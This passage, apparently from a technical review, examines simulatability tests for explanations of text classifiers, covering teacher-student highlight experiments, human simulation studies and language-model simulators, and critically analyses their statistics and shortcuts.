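or 0.9 percentage points. For two separate sets of 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% would be about 1.2 points, so the gain of 2.4 would be twice its standard error. Testing both students on the same reviews usually gives a more precise comparison, and Pruthi and colleagues report the gain as statistically significant. The gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points that separate the gradient, gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT from no highlight at all are too small to mean much. These calculations also leave out how much a student's accuracy varies from one training run to the next.

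Averaging the ranks from all seven pairings of a student with a training method gives a clearer order. Attention comes first with an average rank of 1.4 out of 10, followed by integrated gradients at 2.5 and layer conductance at 3.2. DeepLIFT, LIME, the gradient and gradient-times-input average between 5.3 and 6.3. Random highlights average 7.4, no highlights 8.1 and worthless highlights 9.2. Some ranks varied widely between pairings. With multitask learning, DeepLIFT ranked second for the BERT-large student and tied for last for the BERT-base student.

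### Highlights made by people

Before comparing attribution methods, Pruthi and colleagues checked that their student models could learn from highlights at all. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that would encourage someone to see the film or discourage them from seeing it. People were the teachers here and supplied both the labels and the highlights.

| BERT-base student | 600 examples | 900 examples | 1,200 examples |
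|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Multitask learning | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

They then degraded the highlights by unmarking each marked token with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The correlation between this probability and the student's accuracy was −0.72, so the student generally learned less from worse highlights. But unmarking tokens also shortens the highlight, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a highlight's accuracy from the effect of its length. Moving the marks to other tokens would have kept the length constant.

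Highlights also helped students answer questions about a passage. People had linked each phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. With 500 examples, attention regularisation, which uses the marked words but not the links, raised the F1 score from 28.9 to 31.2. A penalty that also used the links to encourage attention from each question phrase to its partner raised it to 37.3. The benefit of the same explanations therefore depended on how the student used them.

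A poor score is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the method used to train the student model. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that earlier attempts to train classifiers on human highlights had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly, even though the highlights contained useful information about the label.

### How well the rankings agree

Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation,

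$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and the average for random rankings is 0. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

| Rankings compared | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Same student, different training methods | 0.64 |
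| Different students, attention regularisation | 0.65 |
| Different students, multitask learning | 0.47 |
| All pairings of students and training methods | 0.52 |
| Same student design, different hyperparameters | 0.95 |
| Student scores and ERASER scores | 0.39 |

A rank correlation of 0.52 means that two versions of the test put about three-quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order. Pruthi and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but an evaluator who used a single student model could easily rank the middle methods differently. They recommend averaging over several students, training methods and numbers of examples.

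The 0.95 correlation comes from five BiLSTMs with attention that differed in batch size, learning rate and layer sizes. It looks too high, because recalculating it from the average ranks printed for the five gives only about 0.7. Layer conductance, for instance, ranks first in one configuration and ties for fourth in another. The claim that hyperparameters hardly matter therefore needs checking.

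The 0.39 is an average of correlations with the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and these correlations also vary widely. The correlation with sufficiency was 0.76 for rankings from the plain BiLSTM and −0.06 for those from BERT-large with attention regularisation. LIME was the best method on both ERASER scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.32 and a sufficiency of 0.06, but it barely helped the BERT students. Low agreement doesn't show which kind of score is better, though Pruthi and colleagues suggest that removal scores favour LIME because it learns from texts with words deleted, and those scores also test it by deleting words.

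### When random highlights help

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that worthless highlights do no better than none, and that their test therefore resists gaming. This holds for most of their students but not for the plain BiLSTM. With 4,000 examples, it matched the teacher on 71.1% of reviews without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with worthless ones.

The plain BiLSTM's low starting accuracy may explain part of the gain. A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached 85.8% with the same 4,000 examples and no highlights, and the plain BiLSTM reached 85.1% with 8,000. At 4,000 examples the plain model had apparently not yet learned the task well, so almost any additional training signal may have helped. The worthless highlights could also help because the student must infer the label to predict whether the first or second tenth of the review is marked, which gives it more training on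 the main task.

Random highlights are therefore a better control than no highlights. With the plain BiLSTM, attention highlights raise the student's score by 7.0 points over no highlights, but by only 2.3 over random highlights and 0.7 over worthless ones. DeepLIFT gains 3.7 points over no highlights but loses 1.0 against random ones. A careful evaluator would report all three comparisons and repeat the training from several random starts.

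### The same test with people

Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each worker read 60 reviews. For 40 of them, the worker saw the model's prediction with an attention, LIME or random highlight as the explanation. For the other 20, the worker guessed the model's prediction without an explanation. The model is right 93.5% of the time, so workers could guess well just by judging the sentiment themselves. The researchers therefore chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

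The workers guessed correctly 69% of the time after studying attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for random against attention and p = 0.35 for random against LIME).

The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, so this result doesn't show that highlights are useless to people. The ten workers in each group gave 200 answers between them. Even if all workers were equally good at the task, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point gain, which is what attention highlights gave the BERT-base student, would require nearly 300 workers per group. The study also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the three kinds helped.

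The study provides no evidence for the central assumption that highlights that teach a student model will also teach a person. A BERT student learns by adjusting its weights over thousands of examples, which is very different from a person reading 40 reviews. Rankings from student models may not carry over to other models either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found weak or negative correlations between how much attribution-based explanations helped student models and how much they helped a language model that read them while predicting.

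### Whether the test favours attention

Attention highlights rank first with every BERT student. This may only be because attention regularisation trains the student's attention, which would make highlights taken from another network's attention the easiest to copy. Pruthi and colleagues reply that these highlights also did well with multitask learning, including with the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention to regularise.

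Their results only partly answer the objection. Attention highlights are among the best for every student, but some of their lead seems to come from using a student that resembles the teacher. With attention regularisation and 2,000 examples, they scored 1.6 points higher than integrated gradients when the student was BERT-base, which has the same architecture as the teacher, but 0.9 points lower when the student was a BiLSTM with attention. With the plain BiLSTM as the student, layer conductance had a slightly better average rank than attention.

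An experiment on translation had similar results. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) inserted attribution maps from a teacher translation model into the attention layers of a smaller student model. The student keeps the maps during testing, so this test is less strict than the one above. They compared the student's German-to-English output with the teacher's using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. The student scored 54.6 without maps, 75.4 with attention maps, 67.3 with integrated gradients and 59.7 with a gradient-based version of SHAP. In a companion experiment scored against human translations, random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points.

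Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a separate transformer to predict each method's maps from the sentence and its translation. Maps helped the student more when this transformer could recover more of their top three source words, with a correlation between 0.88 and 0.97 across methods. The researchers conclude that maps help most when they resemble something a transformer can produce itself. If so, the score depends on how well a map suits the student as well as on how well it describes the teacher. But noise in the maps could also explain the correlation, since a noisy map would be both hard to predict and a poor guide to the teacher.

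### Gains that shrink with more data

A student with enough examples can learn to imitate the teacher without any explanations, so the gains should fade as the training set grows. Highlights from a question-answering model improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 with 4,000, but the gain had vanished by 16,000. The gain declined more slowly on IMDb, where attention highlights improved the score of a BERT-base student trained with multitask learning by 2.4 points with 4,000 examples and 1.7 with 8,000.

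This isn't a defect if one reads the score as a measure of how much faster the student learns. The BERT-base student matched the teacher on 93.9% of reviews after training on 1,000 examples with attention highlights, but on only 93.6% after training on 4,000 examples without highlights. The attention highlights therefore helped at least as much as 3,000 more labelled reviews. Integrated gradients gave 92.6% with 1,000 examples, the same as 2,000 examples without highlights, so they helped about as much as 1,000 more reviews.

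A gain measured at one training size is weak evidence on its own, so evaluators should include the training sizes among the settings they publish in advance. The size of the highlight also matters. With 2,000 examples and attention regularisation, highlighting the top 40% of tokens by gradient length lowered the BERT-base student's accuracy to 90.6%, two points below its accuracy with no highlights. Attention remained the best method at every highlight size from 5% to 40%.

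### Whether a teachable highlight is a faithful one

Highlights can help a student model match its teacher even if the teacher ignores the highlighted words. Suppose a teacher calls a review positive whenever it contains "great", and 95% of reviews contain either both "great" and "superb" or neither. A student that learns to rely on "superb" will match the teacher on 95% of reviews. If a student without highlights matches it on only 90%, false highlights on "superb" improve the match by 5 points. Correct highlights on "great" could improve it by 10, but the difference would show only on the 5% of reviews that contain one word without the other.

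For the same reason, the word-count highlights that EVAL-X failed to detect would probably score well on this test. Words that tend to occur with the predicted label help a student with only 1,000 examples, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Pruthi and colleagues used random and worthless highlights as controls, but none like these, so their results show that the test resists simple label codes, but not that it resists every unfaithful highlight.

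Accurate highlights can also fail to help a student. If a teacher model labels a text positive when exactly one of two words is present, a correct highlight marks both words. But a linear student can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations of those words being present or absent, whatever the highlights show. Highlights that seem accurate on one test may also teach little for less obvious reasons. Gradient length, for example, nearly always found the single planted token with BERT, but its highlights barely helped the BERT-base student.

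Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared teachability with sufficiency, a removal score. They fine-tuned four language models on six datasets with human-annotated highlights, and compared each model's F1 score with and without attention regularisation. Highlights with good sufficiency scores were no more likely than others to improve the models. BERT gained from the highlights when tested on new topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. This differs from a teacher-student test because the models learned the true labels rather than a teacher's outputs. The results still suggest that a highlight a model can predict from is not necessarily one it can learn from.

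The student test would measure faithfulness better with better-chosen test inputs. In the example above, reviews containing only one of the two words would expose the student that had learned the wrong one. An evaluator could write such reviews, or use a teacher with a planted shortcut and check whether its students learn the shortcut.

### Optimising highlights for teaching

If a good highlight is one that teaches well, it makes sense to search for the highlights that teach best. Pruthi and colleagues suggested this as future work, and Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did it. Their method, SMaT, leaves the teacher unchanged and trains an explainer with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Two optimisations run together:

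$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\bigr]$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{held out}}\bigl[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\bigr]$$

In the first line, the student $S_\theta$ learns to match both the outputs of the teacher $T$ and the explanations $E_\phi$. $L_{\text{sim}}$ measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the explanations $E_S$, drawn from the student's own attention, are from $E_\phi$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two losses. The second line adjusts the explainer so that the trained student does better on other inputs, for which it is given no explanations. Training a student from scratch after every change to the explainer would take too long, so SMaT alternates between single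 training steps for the student and the explainer.

SMaT uses a simple explainer that learns how much weight to give each of the teacher's attention heads when combining them into a single set of scores. For the IMDb classifier, a small model called ELECTRA, it learns 48 weights, many of which end up at exactly zero.

The table shows median simulation accuracy, in per cent, over five students. These students learned from the full set of scores, not from a highlight of the top 10%.

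| Explanation | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

With 500 examples, SMaT's students agreed with the teacher nearly 10 points more often than students without explanations. Its lead over the best fixed method shrank from 6.7 points with 500 examples to 1.4 with 2,000. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where SMaT raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 examples. With 9,000 examples, accuracy was 86.0% with SMaT and 85.9% with the average of all attention heads.

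On a third task, predicting translation quality, Fernandes and colleagues measured the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's. With 4,200 examples, SMaT raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.86. But the gain depended on the function that turns the 48 or more head weights into shares. When they replaced this function with the more common softmax, which never sets a share to zero, the correlation fell to 0.74, lower than without explanations.

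Integrated gradients helped the BERT students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments but lowered accuracy in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Fernandes and colleagues think this may be because they converted the raw scores into a distribution over all tokens instead of selecting the top few per cent. A method's teaching score can therefore change from positive to negative depending on how its attributions are presented to the student.

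### Whether optimised highlights can game the test

Fernandes and colleagues describe earlier explainers that were optimised while the student could still see the explanation, and that learned to reveal the label by marking punctuation or common words such as "the". SMaT removes the reward for such codes by scoring the explainer on how well the student does without explanations. Its explainer can also pass little hidden information to the student, since it can only reweight the teacher's existing attention heads. A more flexible explainer, such as a large network that could mark any words, could pass much more.

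Neither safeguard makes the highlights faithful. Suppose a teacher usually judges film reviews by their wording but follows the star rating in the 2% that contain one. An explainer that always highlights sentiment words and ignores the stars gives wrong explanations for those 2% of reviews, but it loses at most 2 points of simulation accuracy, and less if the wording and the stars usually agree. Optimisation will correct this only if the correction improves average accuracy more than some other change would.

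Fernandes and colleagues also found that SMaT's highlights looked more like human ones. On a set of film reviews with human marks, the area under the curve for picking out the marked words was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average of all attention heads and 0.53 for integrated gradients, where 0.5 is chance. Three volunteers also ranked its image maps above those of three other methods. These results are evidence of plausibility, though Fernandes and colleagues treat them as support for teaching as a criterion. A teacher that is right on 91% of reviews mostly agrees with people, so highlighting what people would highlight is a good way to help a student imitate it. If the teacher relies on something people wouldn't expect, highlighting what people would highlight could hide what an auditor is looking for.

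High simulation accuracy is weak evidence that an explainer is good if the explainer was trained to achieve it, just as a high removal score is weak evidence for highlights optimised for that score. The explainer may suit only the student it trained with, so a fair test would use new students with other architectures, and inputs that were not used to train the explainer or the students. Testing with a teacher that has a planted shortcut would also show whether the highlights that teach best include the planted token.

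## Letting people and language models predict with the explanation in hand

Students in the teaching test must predict the teacher's outputs without seeing any explanations, but people who rely on an explanation can usually see it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can see which parts of her application the explanation marks, and she wants to know what the model would do if she changed them. Researchers therefore also give explanations to a person or language model, called a simulator, that tries to predict the explained model's outputs, and measure whether the explanations make the simulator more accurate.

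*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do with an edited version of the input.

Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation comes with the test input, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME's display, for example, can include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore let people study explanations of some inputs, then tested those people on other inputs without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, people predict the output for an edited input and can still see the explanation of the original, because the edit may have changed the output.

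The counterfactual version is closer to what the loan applicant wants to know, but even a correct highlight may not contain the answer. In the two-word review, for example, a correct highlight marks both "great" and "superb". A reader asked to predict the effect of removing "great" could reasonably expect the output to change, but it would stay the same.

### What people learned from five kinds of explanation

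Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One task used a classifier of sentences from film reviews, and the other used a model that predicts from a table of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four phases:

1. Study 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. Predict the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs.
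3. Study the original 16 again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs on the same new inputs again.

The model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so people couldn't succeed by working out the true label. They also had to answer every question. Otherwise, an explanation that applies to only a few inputs could look good because people skipped the rest.

LIME was the only pure feature-attribution method among the five. Anchor gives rules that nearly guarantee the model's output when they hold. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that ends by changing the model's output. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, with scores for the features behind the similarity, but it explains a model built to work that way. The composite method combines the other four.

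The table shows the change in accuracy after people saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins. The first two columns and the last two split the same 2,166 responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
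| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for the prototypes. If no explanation worked, 20 comparisons at that level would still produce one false positive on average. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0025, and neither result meets that threshold.

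The other 18 results do not show that the explanations are useless. LIME's effect on text, for example, could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The gains may come partly from practice, because every participant saw explanations in the second round and nobody studied the examples twice without explanations.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, but the ratings didn't appear to predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation. People rated the composite among the best, although it produced no clear improvement on either task. A developer who chooses a method because users like it may therefore choose one that doesn't help users predict the model's behavior.

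### Explanations as messages

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to automate them. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message between two players. An explainer $E$ looks at a decision made by a classifier $C$ and sends a message, such as a few words selected from the input. A layperson $L$, who may be a person or another model, has to recover the decision from the message. The communication success rate is

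$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[L(m_i) = C(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $m_i$ is the message about input $x_i$. In the design of Lei and colleagues, the network that selects words is part of the classifier. Here the explainer is separate, so the classifier works the same way with or without it.

A high success rate shows that the message conveys the classifier's decision, but it doesn't show why the classifier made it. The code of full stops and commas described earlier would score 1 with a layperson who had learned it. The score also includes decisions that the layperson could have predicted from the input alone. Treviso and Martins call communication success a criterion for an explanation's plausibility, which is a more modest claim than calling it a criterion for faithfulness.

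### Separating explanations that give away the answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to correct for both problems. They studied explanations written in sentences, which people had mostly scored by their similarity to human explanations. If the right answer is A and the model predicts B, that kind of score can favor an explanation that supports A, because it will look more human than one that supports B.

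Their simulator is T5, a language model they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they sometimes left out the input or the explanation, so T5 learned to predict from either one. For each test example, T5 predicts the output from the input with the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is 1 if adding it to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The explanation counts as leaking if T5 can predict the output from the explanation alone.

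One question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks the output and has a gain of 1. Another question asked when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom". The human explanation, "being able to use", was one of the wrong choices. It doesn't leak the output and has a gain of −1.

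The leakage-adjusted score averages the gains within each group, then averages the two groups with equal weight:

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\overline{\text{gain}}_{\text{leaking}} + \overline{\text{gain}}_{\text{non-leaking}}\Bigr)$$

Suppose method A mostly restates the answer, while method B gives it away only half the time. Each method explains 1,000 outputs.

| Method and group | Explanations | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Average gain |
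|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaking | 900 | 720 | 900 | 0.20 |
| A, non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 50 | −0.10 |
| B, leaking | 500 | 400 | 450 | 0.10 |
| B, non-leaking | 500 | 300 | 350 | 0.10 |

A has a higher plain average than B, 0.17 against 0.10, but a lower adjusted score, 0.05 against 0.10. A's explanations make predictions worse whenever they don't give away the answer, but there are so few of these that they have little effect on the plain average.

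Equal weighting makes the adjusted score imprecise when one group is very small, and undefined when every explanation leaks. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time in e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in ERASER. Only about 30 of 1,000 e-SNLI explanations would therefore not leak, and each would count 32 times as much as a leaking one. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, the standard error of the adjusted score is 0.046, compared with 0.016 for the plain average.

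Some explanations also end up in the wrong group by chance. With e-SNLI's three labels, a simulator guessing from a meaningless explanation will be right about a third of the time, and the explanation then counts as leaking. The groups can contain different inputs for different methods, so a method may do badly on its non-leaking explanations because those inputs were harder.

The leakage check is particularly unsuited to highlights. A simulator trained to imitate the explained model can probably predict the output from a highlight alone if the highlight has good sufficiency, so most good highlights would count as leaking. The check can't distinguish a genuine highlight on "superb" from a highlighted full stop that encodes the output. Hase and colleagues say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and they use the groups only to look for what an explanation adds beyond the answer.

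By this measure, the best method for generating explanations did about as well as people. It wrote an explanation for every candidate answer and then chose among the answers. Hase and colleagues also trained models to produce explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for leaking the answer. This raised the adjusted score in some settings.

### Simulated users trained for one task

People use explanations for more than predicting outputs. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose training a separate simulated user for each task, so that researchers can drop unpromising explanations before paying for a study with people. They generate many examples of what a participant would see, each with the right answer to the participant's question, then train a model on these examples and measure its accuracy on new ones. They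 repeat this for each kind of explanation.

They compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, for which they took the human results from Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether raising a given feature would raise the output. The third was to detect a fault in the training data, in which 10% of the people earning over $50,000 had their age recorded as the average, 38. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. GAM stands for generalised additive model, which adds up a function of each feature and so provides its own explanation.

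| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Detect the faulty ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
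| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

On the last two tasks, whenever one explanation gave the simulated user a large advantage, it gave people a large advantage too. LIME was by far the best explanation for the second task because it estimates the slope near the input, whereas a complete score such as SHAP's may not have the same sign as that slope. LIME was a poor explanation for the third task, so no method is best for every purpose.

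Small differences in accuracy between simulated users did not reliably appear in people. On the second task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. People were also far less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues warn against using a simulated user's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and they recommend considering only statistically significant differences. A trained model can use any information in an explanation, including patterns that a person would never notice.

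The match on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated user received LIME's explanation of each input it was tested on, which probably explains its perfect score, while people in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. The human figures also correspond to Hase and Bansal's results for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual questions. In their forward tests alone, LIME improved accuracy by 5.7 points, within the margin of error.

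### A language model as the simulator

A large language model can act as a simulator without any training for the task. Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini as one to compare highlights with explanations that models write themselves. Three open language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the first question and one model's answer to it, then had it predict that model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with it.

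Hong and Roth turned highlights into text by inserting the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also asked a language model to rewrite the highlighted evidence as a more fluent sentence. For comparison, the answering models wrote either a short justification after their answer or a chain-of-thought rationale (step-by-step reasoning before the answer). The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

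| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highlighted word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten highlight | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought rationale | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth conclude that single words give too little context and that sentences are the most useful highlights. Part of the reason may simply be that GPT-5-mini was not shown the passage. Their formal description of the test includes the passage, but the prompts they print give the model the questions, the first answer and the explanation without it. A highlighted sentence would then supply part of the missing passage, possibly including the answer to the second question, while a single word would supply almost none of it.

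Their control experiment is consistent with this. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added about 4.5 points, while the attribution method's sentence added 16.9. The choice of sentence clearly matters, but this may be because the two questions often concern the same part of the passage. The gain from sentences also depended on the simulator and the wording. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the highlighted sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while the rationale still added 17.9. With GPT-5-mini, naming the most important word after the sentence nearly halved Llama's gain, even though it gave the simulator strictly more information.

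Rationales helped more, but mostly by conveying information that wasn't specific to the model. Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's rationale and asked it to predict another model's answer:

| Rationale written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own rationale is the best guide to its answers, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. On average, a rationale from a different model gives 91% of the benefit. In one case, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, but the second question asked about an Office of Eastern Medicine. Given a rationale that described this mismatch, GPT-5-mini changed its prediction from a made-up date to "not answerable". The rationale provided useful information about the passage, and any competent model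 would have responded to the same mismatch.

The gains from highlights disappeared when Hong and Roth instead trained student models on the explanations. Highlighted sentences changed the students' exact-match scores by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. The students had the full passage during the test, so they didn't need highlights to supply part of it. Rationales still raised the students' scores, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

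### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

A simulator that can do the task itself may be able to predict a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a test called ConSim, on six datasets that include film reviews, news topics and short biographies. The simulator reads a description of the task, 20 examples with the model's outputs and sometimes explanations of those outputs. It then predicts the model's outputs on 20 new inputs. Half of the model's outputs are errors, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score 0.5.

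The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any examples or explanations. A simulator that predicts every correct output must also reproduce 40% of the model's errors to reach 0.7. This is possible because different models often make the same mistakes, especially on inputs that are ambiguous or have doubtful labels.

Comparing each score with the score without explanations corrects for this head start, but it doesn't ensure that a simulator uses the explanations. For three of the four simulators, the most helpful explanations usually added only one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations. When prompted without examples on IMDb, every simulator gave the correct label for over 90% of the reviews but agreed with the explained model on only 45% to 53%, because it was classifying the reviews itself instead of predicting the model's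 output. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's outputs generally lowered the scores.

The test did not help in choosing an attribution method. LIME ranked first of ten, but its average lead over each of the others was between 0.001 and 0.004, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. The test also failed to detect obvious differences in quality between concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal features in words. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the three occupations compared.

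ConSim's remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They added a baseline whose "concept" is the name of the class, so the explanation of a Class_0 output might be "surgeon". This baseline scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation when class names were visible, but 0.138 higher when they were hidden, which was 0.022 above the best of the other concept methods tested. The baseline helped by revealing what the labels meant, and it contains no information about how the model classifies anyone. Highlights could do the same, since a few reviews with "superb" marked would reveal which label means "positive".

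### Making the test harder to shortcut

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's errors, because simulating the model differs most from solving the task on those inputs. If 80% of the test outputs are errors, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores only 0.2. With two classes, however, the test set can contain too many errors. A simulator that notices the model is usually wrong can reverse the correct label and score 0.8 without understanding anything else about the model.

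Poché and colleagues also advise evaluators to choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge. In their experiments, the clearest gains came from distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. They also recommend including a baseline that deliberately leaks the label, using several simulators and favouring the more capable ones, and repeating the test enough times to report the size of each effect as well as its significance. The leaking baseline seems the most valuable of these, because it takes little effort and shows directly whether leaking the label raises an explanation's score. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and used no step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger simulator might make better use of explanations.

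*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, still uses automated simulation to score highlights. The critique applies only in part, because the simulator is a student that learns from the teacher's outputs and so depends less on prior knowledge of the class names. The highlights in the student's input can still leak the output. Testing highlights designed to leak it would show how much leakage raises the score.

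As well as simulation, the thesis measures faithfulness and agreement with human marks, and it argues that no single metric is enough for every task. In one of its studies, highlights that scored well on faithfulness weren't necessarily good indicators of whether a model had used the text supplied to it. This supports testing usefulness separately from faithfulness, provided the test has adequate controls.

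Another way to prevent a simulator from merely solving the task is to ask it whether a specific edit would change the model's behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The simulator reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, which it can't determine just by knowing the function's true range.

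Karvonen and colleagues gave simulators three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or named features. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, even though the simulators were much more capable than those in the ConSim experiments. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The study didn't test highlights, which have a similar limitation because they mark the words that mattered without showing what would happen if those words were different.
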